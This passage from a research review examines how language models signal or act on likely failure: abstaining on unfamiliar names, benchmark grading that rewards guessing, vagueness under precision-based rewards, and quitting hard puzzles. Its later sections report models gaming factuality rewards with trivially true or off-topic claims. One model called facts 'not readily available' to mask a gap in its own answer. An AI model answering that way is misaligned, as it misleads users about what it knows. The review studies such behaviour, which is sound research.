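The model gains 0.9 by calling the calculator when it would otherwise fail, and 0.1 by not calling it when it would succeed unaided. A general preference for the calculator that ignores the signal still gets the gradient of 0.144 from the first example. In this idealised case, training strengthens this preference and the forecast about equally from the start.

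In a real model the signal may be faint, which would make its gradient smaller. The formula also doesn't depend on what *s* represents. If the model fails on exactly the problems with long numbers, a feature that detects long numbers gets the same gradient as one that predicts failure. Training therefore favours a forecast of failure only where it is more accurate than a prediction from the problem's surface features.

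A forecast is also more useful when the safe route carries a penalty. If each calculator call carries a penalty of 0.1, always calling it earns 0.80, while calling it only when necessary earns 0.86. The gain from having a forecast doubles. ChatGPT probably faced no such penalty for writing quatrains. If raters almost always liked them, training did little to reward detecting when another kind of poem would have worked.

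Researchers could tell a habit from a forecast by changing what a model can do without training its choice of opening. They could pick multiplication problems the model gets wrong, teach it the answers with no calculator available, and then offer the calculator again. A model with a fixed habit would keep using the calculator for these problems, because they look the same as before, while a model that relies on a forecast should start answering them itself without further reward. The practice might make the model more inclined to write digits in general, so the researchers would also need to test similar problems they had not taught. They could then suppress the success signal and see whether the model went back to the calculator.

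A poetry version of this test would teach a model new pairs of rhyming words outside any poem. If the model had been avoiding those words because it expected to find no rhyme for them, it should then start ending lines with them.

No one seems to have published either experiment. The interventions in *Therefore I am. I Think* and those by Lugoloobi and Russell come closest, but neither set changed a signal that the model itself was likely to fail.

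## Declining to answer questions about unfamiliar people

A chat model can decline to answer questions about a person who does not appear in its training data, instead of inventing facts. This abstention is the most explicit way to avoid a wrong answer. It is also the closest researchers have come to finding anticipatory avoidance, because they have found an internal signal that controls whether a model declines. But the signal tracks how familiar a name is, and a model can recognise a name without being able to answer the question.

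### A default that familiar names suppress

Lindsey and colleagues examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same model in which they studied rhyming. They found that the model declines by default, treating a person as unfamiliar unless features for known people are active. A question about someone famous, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates those features, which suppress the default, and the model answers.

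This reverses the calculator example, in which a warning that mental arithmetic would fail made the model change its approach. Here, Claude declines by default, and a sign that the name is familiar leads it to answer. In principle, an unfamiliar name doesn't have to trigger anything for the model to decline.

The mechanism can also fail. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whose name is familiar enough to suppress the default of declining to answer. If the model lacks the particular fact in the question, it may then make one up. Mistral 7B seems to have made the same kind of mistake when it gave a wrong birth year for A. A. Milne, an answer that a success probe had scored as likely to be right.

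### Switching recognition on and off

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found something similar in the small open model Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders and break the activations at a single point in the model into features. Some features responded to people and films the model could recall facts about, and others to ones it could not. One feature, for example, detected athletes the model knew. The features distinguished the two groups most clearly at layer 9 of the model's 26 layers.

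*Do I Know This Entity?* reports that steering the model with these features could make it refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about unknown people it would otherwise have refused to discuss.

The second effect, a fluent invented answer in place of a refusal, is the stronger evidence. Many disturbances might make a model refuse, including ones that only damage its recall. An intervention that produces a fluent invention has to remove whatever was preventing the model from answering and leave the rest of its writing intact.

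The two teams used different tools on models from different companies, so the general finding probably doesn't depend on one method. The details are less certain, partly because Ferrando and colleagues tested their features only in English.

Neither result shows where the mechanism comes from. Pretraining could produce the recognition by itself, because a model that recognises a name can better predict what a text will say about that person. Pretraining is less likely to produce the refusals, since people seldom write just to say they have never heard of someone. Later training may have taught the model to decline and linked declining to a signal it already had.

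### Knowing the name but not the fact

*Do I Know This Entity?* concludes that models can have self-knowledge, in the sense of internal representations of their own capabilities. This conclusion has some support, since different models recognise different names. But representing whether a person is familiar is different from representing whether the model can answer a particular question about that person.

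*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), helps to explain why the difference matters. The paper first asks why a model with only pretraining makes up facts at all, even if its training text contains no errors. Its answer starts from an easier task, in which the model sees a statement and judges whether it is valid. Half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The paper proves that, roughly,

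error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

How often a fact appeared in training predicts whether the model will get it wrong, but the signal in Claude and Gemma responds to the person's name. For most people, the name and the facts are about equally common in training, since a person whom few texts mention will also have a birthday that few texts mention. But Karpathy's name, for example, appears in many texts, while some facts about him appear in hardly any.

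The models therefore have only a partial representation of likely failure. Familiarity with a person is a good proxy for being able to answer correctly, but the signal is the same for an easy question about Michael Jordan as for a question about who his first landlord was. The causal evidence is much better than in the earlier cases, because changing the signal changes whether the model declines, and it does so before the model has written a wrong fact. Neither team reports testing whether the refusals vary with the stakes or the audience.

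Researchers could test how much a model relies on the familiarity of a name by asking it both easy and obscure questions about the same person. If it answers the easy questions and declines the obscure ones, it must be relying on more than the name's familiarity. They could also train a model on many sentences that mention an invented person but reveal nothing about them. If the model relies only on the name's familiarity, it should then become more willing to answer questions about that person.

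### Why grading favours a guess

The paper describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of co-author Adam Kalai, with an instruction to respond only if it knew. On three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it declines to answer, even when the guess has only a small chance of being right.

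"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

The policy gradient from the calculator example shows what happens if the same grading serves as a reward in training. Suppose a model declines a question half the time and guesses half the time, and its guesses are right 10 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.05. The gradient on each response is its probability times its advantage:

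- guessing: 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.05) = +0.025
- declining: 0.5 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.025

Training makes the model guess more even though nine in ten of its guesses are wrong, and it would do so at any success rate above zero. Declining never earns more reward than guessing, so even when the model accurately predicts that it will fail, training gives it no incentive to say "I don't know".

### Setting a threshold

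Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing tests instead of adding more tests of hallucination, which the rest would outweigh. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

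This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold. Take *t* = 0.75, which makes the penalty 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60 percent likely to be right can expect

0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and should decline. At 80 percent it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

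A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer changes the sign of the gradients in the earlier example. Guessing now earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, so training pushes the model strongly towards declining. If the model also gets questions it can answer, it scores best by telling the two kinds apart. This scoring therefore rewards the model for predicting whether it will answer correctly, while right-or-wrong grading rewards it for always answering.

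Stating the threshold also lets researchers test whether a model is sensitive to stakes. They could ask the same questions with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and check whether the model declines more often as the threshold rises, and whether it declines the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and leave open whether existing models have it. If an internal signal of likely failure caused the model to decline more often, that would be strategic avoidance, though of a kind most users would want. A penalty could also teach a model to give vaguer answers instead of declining.

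The argument shows which response scores best on a test, but not how much developers train their models towards such tests. It also can't fully explain how models respond, because Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default in 2025, when the incentives Kalai and colleagues describe were already in place. Something in its training must have rewarded declining enough to outweigh those incentives.

### How often current models guess

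Current models differ greatly in how often they decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, run by a company that compares AI models. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. So when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59 percent of the time and otherwise declined or answered only in part. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent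 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The rate can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20 percent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate is now 10 out of 30, or 33 percent. It helps to look at wrong answers as a share of all questions too.

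The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a penalty of 1, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The published figures are enough to calculate four models' shares of wrong answers and their scores with a penalty of 3. Every column except the hallucination rate gives a percentage of all questions or points on the same scale.

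| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79 | 12.0 | 57% | 67 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.6 | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17.3 | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2.1 | 4% | 46 | 42 |

Small mismatches come from rounding. Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's share of right answers are also worked out from the other figures.

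Fable has the highest rate of the four, yet it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus because it knows more. Opus and Argon have nearly the same net score, although Opus mostly answers when unsure and Argon mostly declines. At a penalty of 3, Opus scores far below the other three, which are almost level. The best model therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The last column assumes that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but a behaviourally calibrated model would not.

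Argon's record is the best evidence here that a model declines selectively. About 96 percent of its full answers were correct. If it had declined at random, it would have to know the answers to about 96 percent of all the questions, but no model on the test gets more than 79 percent right. Argon's declining must therefore be closely linked to whether it would have been wrong.

The scores can't show what leads the model to decline. It could be an internal forecast of failure, the familiarity of a name, or a failure to retrieve the fact. The scores also can't show that every wrong answer was a guess. A model that learned a false fact from its training text may be completely confident in it, and so have no signal of doubt that could lead it to decline.

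A low rate alone is not enough to judge a model by, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8 percent. Declining often may also reduce the number of correct answers. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a previous Google model. Argon may be able to answer fewer of the questions, or it may decline some that it could have answered correctly.

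Companies are starting to have a reason to care about these rates. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, it made much the same complaint about grading as Kalai and colleagues. The hallucination rate now counts towards Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, at half the weight of accuracy (5 percent against 10, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). OpenAI and Google compete on the same ranking, so something other than public incentives must explain the gap between Astra and Argon, such as how each company trains its models.

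### Whether reasoning makes models less willing to decline

Many of the strongest models have had extra training to reason at length before they answer. In *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), this training made models 24 percent worse on average at abstaining. The paper tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 sets of questions, including some with no known answer, some that left out necessary information and some that rested on a false premise. The effect appeared even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training covers directly. Larger models were little better at abstaining.

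These questions test something different from questions about unfamiliar people. Nobody can answer them as they stand, so the model has to notice a flaw in the question rather than a gap in its own knowledge. If someone asks in which year Michael Jordan won the Tour de France, recognising his name could even be harmful, because it suppresses the model's default to decline although the question has no answer.

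The result fits the grading argument. Developers commonly train reasoning on problems with checkable answers and reward only correct answers. Every problem has a solution, so the model never gets a reward for declining. But long reasoning could also weaken abstention more directly, by letting the model assume the missing information and then treat its assumption as given. The average figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

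The newer models allow a partial check, because users can set how long they reason. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to get right, was 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. More reasoning made Carbon give more wrong answers, presumably on questions it would otherwise have declined. Wrong answers made up less than 4 percent of all questions at medium effort and 4.6 percent at high effort, so better recall alone, as in the earlier example, can't explain the higher rate.

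Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't show the same pattern. Its share of right answers rose from 77 to 79 percent between high and maximum effort, while the rate implied by its scores stayed at about 57 percent. Reasoning longer on a question also differs from being trained to reason, so neither model's results directly test Kirichenko and colleagues' finding.

A model may fail to abstain even when it has the information it needs. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often don't state that it can't. Similarly, in the calculator study by Cheng and colleagues, probes could detect the need for a tool even when the model didn't call it. For unfamiliar names, steering experiments have shown that an internal signal is connected to refusal. A weaker connection might explain the failures on unsolvable problems.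 Researchers could test this by strengthening the signal for "unsolvable" while a model reasons and counting how often it then declines.

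## Long answers that become vaguer when errors are punished

A model that is asked for someone's birthday and doesn't know it has to guess or decline. In a biography, which makes dozens of claims, the model can avoid mistakes without openly declining, by leaving out details it is unsure of or replacing them with vaguer ones. The reader still gets a fluent biography and may not notice what is missing.

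### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To score a long answer, researchers usually have a language model split it into short claims that each state one fact. They then search for documents about each claim and have a model judge whether the documents support it. FActScore, a widely used version of this method, searches Wikipedia, and a later one called VeriScore uses Google Search. The answer's precision is

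precision = supported claims / all claims

Suppose one biography makes 20 claims and gets 18 right, while another makes five and gets them all right. The second scores higher on precision, 1.00 to 0.90, although it tells the reader 13 fewer true things. If 90 percent of the claims so far are right, adding one that is 80 percent likely to be right lowers the expected score. The biography with the highest expected score therefore contains only the claim the model rates most likely to be right.

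Some graders score an answer 1 if it contains no errors and 0 otherwise, which favours short answers even more. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, a five-claim answer has a 77 percent chance of containing no errors, and a 20-claim answer has a 36 percent chance.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They report that a reward for factual precision alone can teach a model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. If the reward also counts correct facts, a model can get a high reward by giving facts that are irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were "not readily available",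 then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Their full reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, respectively. The table gives averages over six tests. The win rate is how often another model, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

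| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

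In this comparison, rewarding precision alone did not produce thin answers. The model gave more supported claims, but they were less relevant to the question, and adding a reward for detail reduced their relevance further. The "+ 1" in the formula may have helped to prevent thin answers. With it, five right claims out of five score 5/6, or 0.83, and 18 out of 20 score 18/21, or 0.86, so the longer biography now scores higher, though ten out of ten would score higher than both, at 10/11, or 0.91.

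Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded their main model for precision and relevance but not for detail, and its supported claims still rose by 23 percent. Answers did become less detailed in an earlier stage of the same training, when the model imitated the most precise of ten sample answers to each question. Its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 in that stage. Other language models made all these judgements, and the study had no human readers.

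### Whether the missing claims were wrong

Two later studies found clearer losses. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-14B for the average truthfulness of its claims. On one test, its precision rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but its recall (how much of the expected information an answer contains) fell from 0.66 to 0.37. On two other tests, recall held steady, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 37 and 15 percent of the time. They then added a reward for covering a checklist of facts that the original model could state correctly. On the first test, this gave a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.68, both better than the original model's.

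Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded Qwen3-4B only for answers with no unsupported sentences. The share of such answers rose from 21 to 41 percent, while coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 0.46 to 0.33. In creative writing, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent also fell, from 21 to 11 percent. Stories contain few facts to get wrong, so a model that had learned to cut only doubtful claims should have written them much as before. The result looks more like learned avoidance, here a general habit of saying less, although the training may also have damaged the model's writing in other ways.

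*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also used an all-or-nothing reward, but with a much better result. After training, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained.

The model must have used something that distinguishes its right claims from its wrong ones, either an internal signal of confidence or a simple rule such as leaving out exact dates and minor awards. Researchers could test which it used by looking only at dates and checking whether the model kept the ones it would have gotten right.

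The two all-or-nothing rewards differed in ways that may explain the results. Wang and colleagues penalised any unsupported sentence. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalised only contradictions with the documents they had found, and they stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10 percent. When they weakened the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers.

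### Choosing how specific to be

A model can also keep a doubtful claim and make it less specific. "Born in 1887" is more useful than "born in the late nineteenth century" and more likely to be wrong. If a right claim is worth *v*, a wrong one costs *c*, and the claim has a probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

*pv* − (1 − *p*)*c*

The numbers below are invented for a model that has only a rough idea of the date.

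| Claim | Value if right | Chance of being right | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1887 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| Born in the 1880s | 0.6 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Born in the late nineteenth century | 0.3 | 97% | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The decade is the best choice until the penalty for errors becomes large, at which point the vaguest claim is best. A model that was 95 percent sure of the year should give it even when the penalty is 3, because the exact year would then be worth 0.80 and the decade at most 0.60. Precision counts every correct claim as 1 regardless of its value, so the vaguest claim always scores best, even for a model that is nearly certain of the year.

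The values in the table are a matter of judgement, but Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose a way to measure them by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If *n* of the *N* people in a database fit the claim, its information is

1 − log *n* / log *N*

The public database Wikidata listed about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

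By default, language models have tended to give answers that are too specific. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) repeatedly asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born. It answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958, so only the year was right. In a larger test, they sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the answers had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". This method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average when they accepted correct answers at any level of detail. Ordinary answers scored only slightly higher under the same rule, because they were nearly always specific.

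Goren and colleagues applied the idea to long answers from five models. Each model split its own answer into claims and rated its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, it wrote a series of vaguer versions, and the software kept the most specific one that passed a confidence threshold. This reduced the error rate, averaged across different amounts of retained information, by 21 percent for biographies and 13 percent for other subjects compared with deleting doubtful claims.

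The models did much worse when Goren and colleagues simply told them to match their level of detail to their confidence as they wrote. For the same amount of information, their error rates were 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on the other subjects. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly told Mistral-7B to include only information it was 90 percent confident in. Only 3.8 percent of its biographies were then at least 90 percent accurate, compared with 5.5 percent without the instruction. The share rose to 12.6 percent when they trained it on its own biographies with the least confident facts removed. As with the calculator, these models had some information about their likely errors but made little use of it while writing.

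### What hedging words tell a reader

A model can hedge a claim with "I think" or "probably" instead of making it vaguer. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls an answer faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's confidence in it. To be faithful, a model with high confidence that Barack Obama is a politician but low confidence in his birth year should hedge only the year.

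In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use each hedging phrase at a consistent level of confidence. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and counting the new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these scores for each phrase, testing 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

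Within one set of questions, a phrase's average was a fair guide to the model's confidence in new sentences, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the average from one set was used on another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different phrases were also close together. Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently across sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the unhedged sentences were left out. A reader can therefore learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but usually little from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

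The link to accuracy is weaker still. Across sets of questions, the correlation between a phrase's average confidence and the model's accuracy ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.70 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. A high correlation means that "I think" goes with lower confidence on hard tests than on easy ones, so the phrase's meaning changes with the subject. This is little help to a reader, because it does not show that the hedged sentences within a test are the ones most likely to be wrong.

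Readers also disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence of "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" at between 45 and 65 out of 100. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, prefer less precise claims to hedged ones for this reason. A reader can check whether "born in the 1880s" is true without deciding what "probably" means.

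### Serving the reader or protecting the score

The best argument for hedging is that a model that withheld every doubtful claim would also withhold many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of published results. To cut its errors to 5 percent by staying silent, the model would have to discard 52 percent of its right answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28 percent. If it hedges instead, the reader gets all of these answers and knows which ones to check.

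Hedging works only if it is selective. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that a model that hedges everything gives the reader no information about any particular claim. They also warn that training may teach a model to imitate careful language without drawing on its own confidence, for example by hedging whenever a name is rare. Some users also prefer decisive answers, which gives developers a reason to train models not to hedge.

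Evidence that vagueness protects a model's score comes from grading that punishes errors and ignores omissions. For comparison with their own method, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with VeriScore's precision as the reward. The model drifted towards general statements that were trivially true. Its rate of wrong claims in long answers fell from 62 to 41 percent, but its score on a test of general helpfulness dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. With their own reward, wrong claims fell further, to 37.5 percent, and helpfulness barely fell, to 53.9, so the first model's extra vagueness did not make it more accurate than the second.

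A single vague sentence could come from either kind of training. Telling honest hedging from evasiveness requires knowing whether the vagueness follows the model's own uncertainty. If a biography says "born in the late nineteenth century", researchers can ask the model for the year many times. If the answers scatter across several decades, the vague wording accurately reflected what the model could say. If the model answers 1887 every time, uncertainty doesn't explain the wording, and a habit or a reward for safe claims probably does.

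It also matters whether the reader can tell what is missing. Someone who reads "Born in the 1880s, though I'm not sure of the year" knows that the exact year is missing and why. "Born in the 1880s" may be just as accurate, but it looks like an ordinary choice of style. Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers in high-stakes settings when a system has made claims less specific. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their trained models sometimes acknowledge uncertainty about particular facts, but most of the 16 claims missing from an average biography presumably disappeared without comment. Such omissions aren't deceptive in themselves, since every biography leaves things out.

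The answer about Leon Wildes is worse. The model described the details of his work as "not readily available", which presented a gap in its own answer as a gap in the public record, and then filled the rest of the answer with immigration law. This is evasive, but it doesn't show that the model was withholding facts it had learned, because a reward that counts correct facts on any subject would produce the same reply.

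## Hard puzzles and costly jobs: whether models quit or decline

A vague biography can pass for a good one, but a puzzle solution or a computer program either works or doesn't. A model can avoid failing at these tasks only in more visible ways, by stopping partway, admitting that it has found no solution, or declining the task. In most experiments, models do this too rarely. They do sometimes cut very long answers short, and in 2025 researchers disagreed publicly about whether the models were giving up.

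### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of *n* disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first moves the *n* − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. Then the player moves the largest disk and stacks the others on it again. If M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves,

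M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. No single move is hard to work out, but each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to write out every move without tools. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon solved almost nothing. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but then wrote less near the size where they started to fail, although most were far below their 64,000-token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues saw this drop in reasoning as a basic limit on how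 these models reason, but it also looks like the models were giving up on puzzles they expected to fail.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were saving space. He quoted one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, the full list takes roughly 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 10,230 for ten and 40,950 for twelve. It first exceeds the limit at 13 disks, with 81,910 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before that point, and suggested that they misjudge how much they can write. He also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The programs were nearly always right, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

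Shortening can't explain most of the failures that Shojaee and colleagues analysed. If a model had only cut a correct list short, the moves it did write would all be legal. In a revised version of their paper, they report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 for eight disks, and within about the first 100 for ten. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The models knew the method, as Lawsen's programs show, but made mistakes carrying it out move by move. His explanation may still cover some failures missing from the data, because Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the format they had requested, which could have excluded answers that openly broke off.

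The drop in reasoning is harder to explain. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models often skip the working and go straight to the final list, which would shorten their reasoning. Early failure can also lower the total. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a model worked through the puzzle in stages, and total token use again fell from eight disks upwards, partly because attempts that failed at an early stage had used fewer tokens. Neither side tested whether a signal of likely failure made the models write less. If the models did cut their work short on purpose, the evidence suggests that they were avoiding length rather than error. They could have learned this from people, who seldom write out a thousand moves.

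The original paper also missed a chance to test whether models give up when they should. It included river-crossing puzzles that are impossible with the boat provided, and counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen objected that this penalises a model for recognising that a puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those puzzles, and neither paper reports how often a model recognised that they were impossible.

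### Small errors over a thousand moves

If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

*p* to the power of 2ⁿ − 1

A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would solve five disks 73 percent of the time, seven disks 28 percent, eight disks 8 percent and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. Its accuracy would therefore collapse within a few disks even though its reliability per move stayed the same. Its first error on a long list would come at around move 100 on average, roughly where Shojaee and colleagues found it for ten disks. The fit isn't exact, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks more than 73 percent of the time, and it sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks after getting past move 100 with ten.

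This makes a sudden collapse weak evidence about how a model reasons. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50 percent once puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But they use the formula above for the Tower of Hanoi, and it gives an abrupt fall for any model that makes occasional mistakes. They also place the collapse at the size where accuracy falls fastest, a point that every falling curve has, even a gradual one.

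Newer models do much better when software splits up the work. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh conversation. OpenAI's o4-mini then had an error rate of at most 8 percent on every step, in puzzles of up to twelve disks. With error rates this low, the software can ask for each move several times and take the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach on a 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves.

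Voting failed on a second puzzle, in which two rows of checkers have to swap places, because a model made the same mistake on the same few steps every time. Looking ahead helped. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started there, 74 percent of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had models write eight steps at a time whenever their single-step answers disagreed. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers on each side 80 percent of the time. The disagreement is a sign of likely error and leads to a change of method, but the software detects it and makes the change, rather than the model.

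Writing a program is the safer way to solve these puzzles, as using the calculator is for multiplication. A model that expected to make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves would do best to write one. Shojaee and colleagues, like Pushkin and Abbé, ruled this out because they wanted to measure the models' own reasoning, so their experiments can't show whether a model would have chosen to write a program.

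### Wrong answers in place of giving up

A puzzle with a short answer is a better test of quitting, because the answer's length gives a model no reason to stop. In Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V3.2, on Countdown problems with three to eight numbers. Errors rose steeply as the problems included more numbers, and Qwen3-8B got more than 65 percent of the hardest problems wrong. Yet the models almost never said they couldn't find an answer.

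Telling the models to give up when they could not solve a problem helped only a little. On the hardest problems, they still went ahead with more than 80 percent of the attempts they should have abandoned. The larger Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up more often when told to, but the instruction had no effect on gpt-oss-120b.

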